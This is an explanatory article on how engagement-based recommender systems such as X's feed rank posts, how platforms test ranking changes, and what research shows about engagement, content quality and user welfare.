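# How recommender systems go wrong when they optimise short-term engagement or revenue

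## What does a recommender system optimise?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on YouTube, films on Netflix, products on Amazon, or advertisements. Platforms need one because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. Many social media feeds once showed the newest posts first, but most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing, or spending time watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates this change in ranking to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 for Reddit.

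A platform's managers care about clicks and likes mainly as a means to other goals. They want people to find the service worth using, to keep coming back, and to bring in revenue for years. Retention usually means whether users keep coming back, and platforms often measure it by daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use the service on a given day. A change in retention can take months to appear, and nobody can tell from a server log how much value a person got from a video. Platforms therefore rely on proxy metrics, quantities they can measure quickly and use in place of outcomes that are slow or hard to measure.

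### From candidates to an ordered feed

X is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its ranking code. In March 2023, when it was still Twitter, it released code along with the first engagement formula that any major social media platform had made public, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A large update followed in August 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through the updated code from start to finish.

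When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a search model finds others elsewhere on the platform. A ranking model then estimates about sixty quantities for each candidate. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The models are elaborate, but Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that the most informative inputs are often just the past rates at which this user has engaged with similar items and other users have engaged with this one.

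The ranking score is the weighted sum of these predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this post, such as liking it, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reports, have negative weights. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

X then adjusts the summed scores. It reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, a third to 43.75%, and later ones further, to a floor of 25%. It reduces posts from accounts the viewer does not follow to 75%. The system picks 50 posts, removes any that fail a visibility check, and shows 35. According to Cunningham and colleagues, other platforms use much the same core, a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some of those terms are quality scores,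 such as a spam score, which rate an item regardless of who views it.

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main positive weights in the August code: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weight on a report was −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of the action, not by a count of past actions, so rare actions need large weights to affect the order of posts. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.05 and the report term subtracts 0.0234. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

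### Ranking three posts by hand

This example uses three invented posts, all from accounts the viewer follows: a holiday photo, a provocative claim about a local election, and a guide to repairing a bicycle. To keep the arithmetic short, it counts only four actions. Three have the weights just given. The fourth is a tap on "not interested". Mick, a user who comments on successive releases of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts its August weight at −43.2.

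| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election claim | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.297 |
| Bicycle guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.257 |
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.227 |

The election claim scores 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.002 × 20 − 0.004 × 43.2, or 0.030 + 0.400 + 0.040 − 0.173 = 0.297. The viewer is less likely to like it than either of the others and four times as likely to reject it, but it comes first because the 8% chance of a reply adds 0.400, which outweighs all the other terms.

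If the weight on replies drops from 5 to 2 while the posts, the viewer and the other weights stay the same, the election claim falls from the top of the feed to the bottom. The guide then scores 0.227, the photo 0.167 and the election claim 0.057. The election claim leads only when the reply weight is above about 4.4.

X's code contains a switch of this kind, which adds 15 to the reply weight for an author's original posts if the viewer and the author follow each other. If the person who posted the holiday photo follows the viewer back, the photo's score under the August weights rises to 0.527 and it ranks first.

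Companies often change these weights. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as ten likes. By Mick's reading of a later release, the weight on a like has since risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" has changed to −55.72.

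A company that cares about retention wants the weights that maximise it over the long run, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, practitioners have no consensus on the best way to find them. Cunningham points out that a click can be observed directly, whereas a single item's contribution to a user's long-run retention never can. Experiments can help, but each set of weights needs a large and long-running test, so a platform can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Estimates from past usage data are more precise but biased, because people who reply a lot may differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether they stay.

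### Four levels of objective

A metric can serve as an objective at four levels, of which the ranking score is the lowest. The table below adapts this hierarchy from Cunningham and colleagues. In the table, an impression is one showing of an item to a user, and a holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom the platform withholds a change for months or years.

| Level | What people or software do with the metric | Typical metrics | Time span |
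|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Managers judge the whole company or a team by it | DAU, revenue, share of impressions that break the rules | Quarters or years |
| Team goal | A team compares users who have its new features with a holdout | Change in DAU, impressions or quality | 6–12 months |
| Launch decision | Staff decide whether to release one change after an A/B test | Change in clicks, impressions or quality | 1–2 weeks |
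| Ranking score | Software orders items by it | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Every time a feed loads |

The statement "the platform maximises engagement" can be true at one level and false at another. Applied to the ranking score, it means that the software sorts items chiefly by predicted clicks, replies and similar actions, which is true of most large platforms. Applied to launch decisions, it means that staff release the changes that raise engagement in a test. Applied to team goals, it means that a group of engineers must raise engagement by the end of the year. A team may, for example, add a spam penalty to the ranking score, so that the software no longer sorts purely by engagement, but release the penalty only if total clicks go up.

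As a claim about the whole company it is probably wrong. Cunningham, a former platform data scientist, writes that leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get it. Leaders would also accept a substantial short-term loss of DAU if someone could show with confidence that more would follow later. This is an insider's judgement, though public reporting fits it: most listed platforms publish a single non-financial metric in their quarterly results, the number of active users, and Cunningham knows of none that publishes total engagement. It is hard to check from outside, because many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, and such changes cannot show which of the two decided the matter. (Engagement ranking does raise retention when compared with a chronological feed.)

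Companies nevertheless often give individual teams short-term engagement targets. Cunningham says they do this mainly because engagement is easier to measure. An engineer with such a target has a reason to release a change that the company's leaders would reject if they could see its effect two years later.

### A/B tests and holdouts

Most decisions at the launch level rest on A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares the results. To test the lower reply weight from the example above, the platform would give half of the enrolled users a feed with a weight of 5 and the other half a feed with a weight of 2. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, habits, free time and everything else. Any later difference between them comes from either the weight or chance.

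The larger the groups, the smaller the difference that chance is likely to produce between them. If each group has n users and the metric varies between users with a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about σ√(2/n). If users see an average of 100 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 150, and each group has a million people, the standard error is about 0.21 posts. A difference of half a post, or 0.5%, is more than twice that, so by the usual convention the platform would treat it as real. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error would be ten times as large, and the same effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. This is why very large platforms can tune their feeds for gains of a fraction of a percent.

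*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It estimates that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000, and Meta, by its own account, hundreds of thousands.

Most of these tests are short. According to the workshop, a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, depending on how quickly users' behaviour reveals an effect. A social media platform may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. In an earlier study that Sigerson and colleagues cite, most experiments across 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less. But at least seven platforms have run tests of single features that lasted three months or more. Facebook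 tested a change to notifications for over a year, Pinterest did the same with badges, and Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

A holdout uses the same random assignment but runs for longer. It may withhold a single change from a group of users, or it may withhold everything a team has released over half a year to measure the combined effect. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological feed and maintained that comparison for years. The drawback of a holdout is that the people in it go without features that the company believes are improvements.

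Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed unanimously that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, and that typical experiments can't feasibly run long enough to observe those outcomes. Platforms usually run a short test and extrapolate. In the standard problem that Sigerson and colleagues consider, a platform must use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change to its ranking algorithm will affect daily active users after six months. The estimate is one of several inputs to the decision, and staff also weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

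### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem with optimising a proxy was known before recommender systems existed. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He was writing about regularities such as those linking the money supply to the rest of the economy. A central bank might try to control one quantity by setting another that had moved with it for years, and find that the two no longer moved together. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about the auditing of universities.

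In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a social indicator has in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. His example was school achievement tests, which can be useful indicators under ordinary teaching. Once scores become the goal, they are a poorer measure of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse. This damage to the underlying activity is not part of Goodhart's original remark, which is about a correlation that breaks down.

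Neither law predicts how fast a proxy decays or implies that every proxy must become useless. In recommender systems, a proxy can fail in three ways, which have different causes and need different remedies.

A proxy can select the wrong items. The election claim in the worked example ranks first because people are likely to reply to it, whether or not they are glad afterwards that they saw it. This can happen on the system's first day, even if nobody wrote their posts with the ranking in mind.

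People can also adapt to the metric. If the author of the bicycle guide notices that posts with many replies are shown to more people, the next guide may open with an insult to people who ride electric bicycles. Raising a metric without raising the value it stands for is called gaming. It changes which items people produce as well as how the items are ranked.

Finally, a metric can move differently in the short run than in the long run. A feed with more arguments may bring people back more often this week but less often next year, once they have learned what the app now offers. A better metric does not by itself solve this problem. A platform that cares about daily active users and counts them directly can still reach the wrong conclusion if it stops counting after seven days.

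## Why does the most engaging content tend to be of lower quality?

Most large platforms gave up chronological feeds because people spend more time on ranked ones and come back more often. According to Cunningham, ranking by engagement typically raises long-run DAU by a single-digit percentage and time spent by a double-digit one. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main public comparisons:

| Platform | Date | Length of comparison | Result in the chronological group |
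|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2018 | 10 days | Time spent 3% lower and still falling |
| Facebook | 2020 | 3 months | Time spent 20% lower |
| Instagram | 2020 | 3 months | Time spent 10% lower |
| Twitter | From 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

The 2020 figures come from a study by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* describes how they randomly assigned consenting users to a ranked or chronological feed around the US presidential election. The volunteers were heavy users. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological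 group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (137 against 173, where the average user is 100).

In a more recent experiment that did not depend on a platform's cooperation, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to keep to an assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance.

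Ranking does not always increase short-run revenue. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes a leaked report on a test from February 2018, perhaps the one in the table, in which a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. These users engaged much less and hid 50% more posts. But they also scrolled further to find something interesting, so they saw more ads and earned Facebook more revenue. Techdirt points out that annoyed users might eventually have left. A team that judged the change only by short-run revenue would have chosen the feed that people liked less.

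None of these experiments compared pure engagement ranking with pure chronology. The ranked groups saw feeds ordered by the platforms' full ranking scores, not just engagement predictions, and the chronological groups usually kept some quality filters and rules against repetition. The experiments also measured only the people whose feeds changed. When a user comments less, their friends have fewer reasons to open the app, so Cunningham expects the total effect of ranking to be larger than the measured one.

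### How bait can outrank quality

Suppose that the stock of posts is fixed and that a post's engagement E is the sum of two parts, its quality q and its bait b:

E = q + b

Quality is how good the post is by some objective standard, such as accuracy. Bait is everything else that attracts a click or a reply, such as a headline that withholds the key fact. The platform observes only E. If one post has a point more engagement than another, the difference in quality to expect is the slope of a regression of q on E:

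slope = cov(q, E) / var E = (var q + cov(q, b)) / var E

The variance (var) measures how spread out a quantity is and equals the square of its standard deviation. The covariance (cov) is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The variance of E is var q + var b + 2cov(q, b).

If quality and bait are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their covariance is zero, the variance of E is 1 + 4 = 5, and the slope of quality on engagement is 1/5, or 0.2. A post that is five points more engaging than average is, on average, one point better and has four points more bait. Ranking by engagement improves the feed, although most of what it selects for is bait.

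Now suppose bait and quality have a correlation of −0.6. Their covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of E is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The slope is (1 − 1.2)/2.6, or about −0.08. A post that is five points more engaging than average has 5.4 points more bait and is about 0.4 points worse in quality, so a platform that picked the most engaging posts would show worse ones, on average, than a platform that picked at random.

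With these standard deviations, the slope is negative when the correlation is below −0.5. In general, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of quality divided by that of bait. If bait varies less than quality, the threshold is below −1, which no correlation can reach, so the most engaging posts are always better than average. The argument therefore holds only if bait varies more than quality and tends to accompany poor quality. It also assumes that the relation is linear, which is exactly true if q and b are jointly normal. In real feeds, the relation may differ for the most engaging posts.

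Cunningham explains why clickbait tends to be of poor quality by imagining two kinds of publisher. Honest ones choose the most clickable headlines that are true, while dishonest ones choose the most clickable of all, true or false. The most clickable headlines will then be false more often than average. Readers learn some scepticism, but any intriguing headline might be true. In a formal version of the model, headlines below a certain level of appeal are always true, and above that level readers discount a headline in proportion to its appeal. If there are equal numbers of each kind of publisher, half the headlines with twice that level of appeal are false.

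The problem is worse for content that people can't judge on the spot, such as factual claims, than for jokes or photos, where their immediate reaction is a fair guide to quality. Cunningham compares this to a market that sold apples only by their looks, which would offer beautiful apples with little taste.

### How retention can rise while quality falls

Engagement ranking can raise retention and lower quality at the same time, even if quality is good for retention. Two signals can each go with a third quantity and still be negatively related to each other. Cunningham gives a formula for this case. Let a be the correlation of engagement with a post's contribution to retention, c the correlation of quality with that contribution, and g the correlation between engagement and quality. If all the quantities are in standard deviations and jointly normal, then:

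expected contribution = [(a − gc) × engagement + (c − ga) × quality] / (1 − g²)

Suppose, for illustration, that engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with retention and quality has a correlation of 0.2. If engagement and quality are unrelated, a platform that wants retention should give them weights of 0.30 and 0.20 in its ranking score. If the correlation between them is −0.2, the weights rise to about 0.35 and 0.27. The platform should therefore still include engagement when the correlation is negative, but a quality score becomes more useful because posts that people engage with tend to be of lower quality, which the engagement predictions miss.

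### The evidence that engaging posts are worse

Much of the evidence comes from Facebook, and Cunningham and colleagues list most of it. In 2016 BuzzFeed reported that half of the most engaging Facebook posts about that year's US election were misinformation, far above the average rate. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own measure, the Feed Unified Scoring System.

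In 2020 Facebook also surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and compared their answers with the posts' reach. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, had more "bad" ratings and fewer "good" ones than average. The survey didn't measure accuracy. According to Cunningham, people's ratings can differ from objective quality scores, since people often call misinformation informative.

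The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, examined the lists of the 20 most-viewed links and posts that Facebook released over 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% failed a basic check because the account was anonymous, the content was copied, the page belonged to a spam network, or the post broke Facebook's rules. Lists of 20 items are weak evidence about the rest of the feed. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active adult users in the United States, found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small share of users accounted for much of the exposure.

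Other evidence comes from the language of social media posts. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel found that each additional moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12% more likely to be shared. In the same year, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that people shared Facebook and Twitter posts about the opposing political group roughly twice as often as posts about their own. Words for the opposing group were 6.7 times as strongly associated with sharing as moral-emotional words were. These findings are weaker evidence about quality, because an accurate report of an injustice may contain a lot of moral language.

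More recent data from Facebook also show lower-quality news drawing more reactions. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. Low-quality outlets received an average of 2,924 reactions per post, medium-quality ones 1,433 and high-quality ones 915. High-quality outlets posted about twice as often as low-quality ones, but these averages imply that they still received fewer reactions in total, roughly 2.3 billion against 3.5 billion. A few large outlets strongly affect such averages, and the sample of 40 does not represent all news on Facebook. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped demoting political content in early 2025, reactions to news rose, especially for low-quality outlets.

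Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in X's ranked feed and the first 100 in its chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while political activists appeared 27% more often and entertainment accounts 21% more often. The ranked feed therefore shifted away from sources that employ editors, although a news organisation's post is not always better than an activist's.

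Practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that the link between high engagement and low quality was strongest for political and health content, and for posts that reach people through long chains of resharing. They did not find it everywhere. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, but kept counting them for other posts.

### What engagement ranking would do on Reddit

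Few people outside the platforms have been able to estimate what a feed would contain if it maximised only engagement. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, made this estimate for Reddit's largest politics community, where users post and discuss news articles. Moehring measured engagement by the number of comments and quality by the credibility rating of the article's publisher.

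The main difficulty was that an article at the top of the page gets more comments partly because it is at the top. Moehring used a public copy of Reddit's code to recompute the score that ordered the posts. When one post's score barely passes another's, the two swap places but little else about them changes, so the jump in comments is due to position alone. Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments by 43.6%. After accounting for position, Moehring could estimate which publishers each user preferred to comment on, and then simulate other feeds.

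The simulated feed that maximised each user's comments lowered quality for only some users. It showed even more articles from less credible publishers to people who usually commented on them, while people who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so. In the formula above, the slope of quality on engagement may be positive for one user and negative for another, and an average over the whole platform does not show this difference.

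Moehring also simulated feeds that explicitly favoured credible publishers. The most extreme version, which maximised engagement with credible publishers, reduced total engagement by 5.0%. A milder version raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain, while reducing total engagement by only 2.0%. A platform can start by swapping posts that have nearly the same predicted engagement but different credibility, but each further swap loses more engagement.

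These are simulations of comments in one community. They hold the supply of articles fixed and do not show whether people would return more or less often over the following months.

### Do the correlations come from the ranking itself?

A ranked feed can create a negative correlation between engagement and quality that does not exist among all posts. In a pool of 400 posts, with 100 for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, the two are unrelated. A feed that ranks on both will drop the 100 posts that are low on both. Among the 300 that remain, every low-engagement post is high-quality, but only half of the high-engagement posts are. An analyst who saw only those 300 would conclude that engaging posts tend to be of lower quality.

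Cunningham points out that it is unclear whether Facebook's 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those users saw. The lists of most-viewed posts have a similar weakness, because the ranking helped decide which posts got onto them. The practitioners who met with Cunningham and colleagues knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of an underlying negative relation between engagement and quality. Their judgment is informed, but outsiders can't check it.

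Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) provide a better test in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They analysed more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, shared in January 2024 on seven platforms, including X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Mastodon. They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, so differences in follower count or writing skill could not explain the result. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites received about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern held on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking can't be the only cause.

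The effect is small compared with some earlier claims, and it seems to come more from weak engagement with well-known outlets such as the *New York Times* than from unusually high engagement with low-quality ones. High-quality news received more engagement in total because people posted far more of it. On X, the link between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as that between low quality and engagement. X may have ranked some low-quality posts lower, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

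Experiments can show whether a type of content causes engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Cunningham had found an earlier version of the results odd, partly because the estimated effect on Facebook was so large, with a 20% drop in consumption from hiding the most toxic 7% of content. Toxic content also differs from low-quality content such as clickbait. Cunningham writes that platforms often lose retention when they demote offensive material, but gain it when they demote material that disappoints people.

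### Why did chronological feeds carry more untrustworthy content?

Two large experiments seem to contradict the idea that engagement ranking favours poor content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises research in which a chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but cut uncivil content by almost half. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), which used data from November 2021, found a slightly lower rate of insults and similar content in ranked timelines than in chronological ones. People with ranked timelines still saw more of this content in total, because they saw more posts of every kind.

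Both experiments compared a chronological feed with one ranked by a score that already included quality terms. Including quality can reverse the relationship between a post's ranking score and its quality, as the example with a correlation of −0.6 shows. If the platform ranks by E alone, quality falls by an average of 0.08 for each unit increase in the score. If it ranks by E + 0.5q instead, quality rises by 0.3/2.65, or about 0.11, per unit. The feed then shows better posts than a random selection would, although engagement is still as poor a signal of quality as before.

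When Facebook turned off ranking in a 2018 test, people saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher explained that the normal feed "massively" reduced the distribution of these posts because they constantly drew complaints about quality.

The 2020 study tested an unusual version of Facebook's ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the experiment overlapped with 63 emergency changes Meta made around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy content's share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in this period.

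These changes probably explain only part of the result. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the share in the ranked feed would still have been about 22% lower without them. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods did not match exactly. The remaining gap could come from the quality terms Facebook ordinarily used in ranking, from engagement predictions that happened to favour better sources, or from untrustworthy pages that filled the chronological feed by posting often.

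To separate these explanations, a platform would have to keep the engagement predictions and remove only the quality terms. Facebook did something close to this when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. According to an internal document from 2019, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else after a month, and the terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show ads had made the most difference.

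## Do users want what engagement ranking shows them?

People may have good reasons to want posts with low quality scores. Someone might read celebrity gossip to unwind after work, for example. So engagement ranking might lower the quality of the posts users see and still give them what they want.

"What users want" can be judged by what they engage with, whether they keep coming back, or whether they are better off, and these can differ. A person might watch forty short videos in bed, open the same app the next evening, and wish on both nights that they had gone to sleep. Their engagement and retention would look good, even though they think the time was wasted. Retention can also miss financial harm, because someone who loses money to a scam advert may still return the next day.

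Platforms can't directly measure how well off their users are, which economists call welfare, so they usually assume that people's choices show what they want. This approach, known as revealed preference, implies that a person who watches a video wants it and that a person who keeps opening an app benefits from it. The alternative is to ask people what they want, and their answers are called stated preferences.

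### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how revealed preference can mislead even a well-meaning platform. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The empty bowl doesn't show whether the guests loved the crisps or ate them while hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of each user. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and the model treats its valuation as the user's own. Once the app is open, the impulsive self reacts first to each item. With probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness", it wants another item and the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue.

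After each item, the deliberate self remains interested with probability q, so on average it wants 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q), items. Once that interest ends, the user leaves as soon as the impulsive self no longer wants to continue. The user sees at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items.

Let v be the average value of an item while the deliberate self is interested, and W the value of whatever the user would otherwise have done in that time. Then:

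session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value is negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants ten videos on average. Compared with doing something else, they gain 1 from each of these and lose 1 from each unwanted video. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

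| Moreishness (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles the length of a session and removes 90% of its value. The user still comes back because a visit is worth slightly more than nothing. At 0.92, a visit would bring 11.5 unwanted videos and have a value of −1.5, so the user goes "cold turkey". The platform sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

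The platform could not have detected the problem from session length alone, because it could also have reached 19 videos by raising q to about 0.947 and leaving p at zero. The user would then have wanted all 19, and the session would have been worth 19 instead of 1.

Moreish content can also be good for people, since a video that is hard to stop watching is often more enjoyable. If each video in the example is worth 2 + p instead of 2, the value of a session at first rises with p, reaching a maximum of about 14.7 when p is 0.68 and the session is 12 videos long. After that, the extra unwanted videos outweigh the extra enjoyment. A platform that kept maximising session length would push p to 0.95, where sessions last almost 30 videos and are worth nothing to the user.

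Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, meaning that it leaves people wanting more, or it can hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

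The model is theoretical and assumes that the deliberate self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. A user who returns is therefore never worse off than they would be without the platform, though they may be much worse off than with a different feed. A platform can make its regular users worse off than if it did not exist only if something else happens, such as users misjudging their own future behaviour or other people's use making it hard to leave.

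### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why recommending whatever people would value most on reflection can fail as a remedy. For example, one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In the model, each item has an enrichment value e, which is what the user wants to get out of it, and a temptation value t, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score, λe + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The options always include something off the platform. The following example uses invented numbers and sets λ at 0.25.

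| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls through the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gets 5. If it recommends all three, the user picks the cat videos and gets 2, which is worse than if it had recommended the science show alone. A platform that ranks by clicks would also put the cat videos first. The user would still get more from them than from a platform that recommended only the documentary, which the user won't watch.

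Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 users and 250 items. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the items on it, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by enrichment alone. When the alternatives were more enriching, such as revising for an exam, ranking by clicks kept users away from them. The best strategy in every case was to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user would choose something else.

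These results come from simulations, including one that combined real film ratings with invented clicks. The model also fits services where people choose what to watch, such as Netflix and YouTube, better than feeds where people consume a post as soon as they see it.

### Asking people about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants, for each tweet, whether they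 wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about the opposing side. It also made them angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a little happier, by 0.12.

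Overall, people therefore prefer what engagement ranking shows them, but this preference is tiny compared with the effect of ranking on behaviour. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Milli and colleagues studied only the top of each feed at one point in time, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with users' values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them to rate how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement, were to them. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed,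 and examined which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a person's values and those in the available posts was 0.30, but the correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

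This is probably because people reply to posts they disagree with. The posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to showed almost no correlation (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's ranking formula gives them far more weight than likes. A person who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

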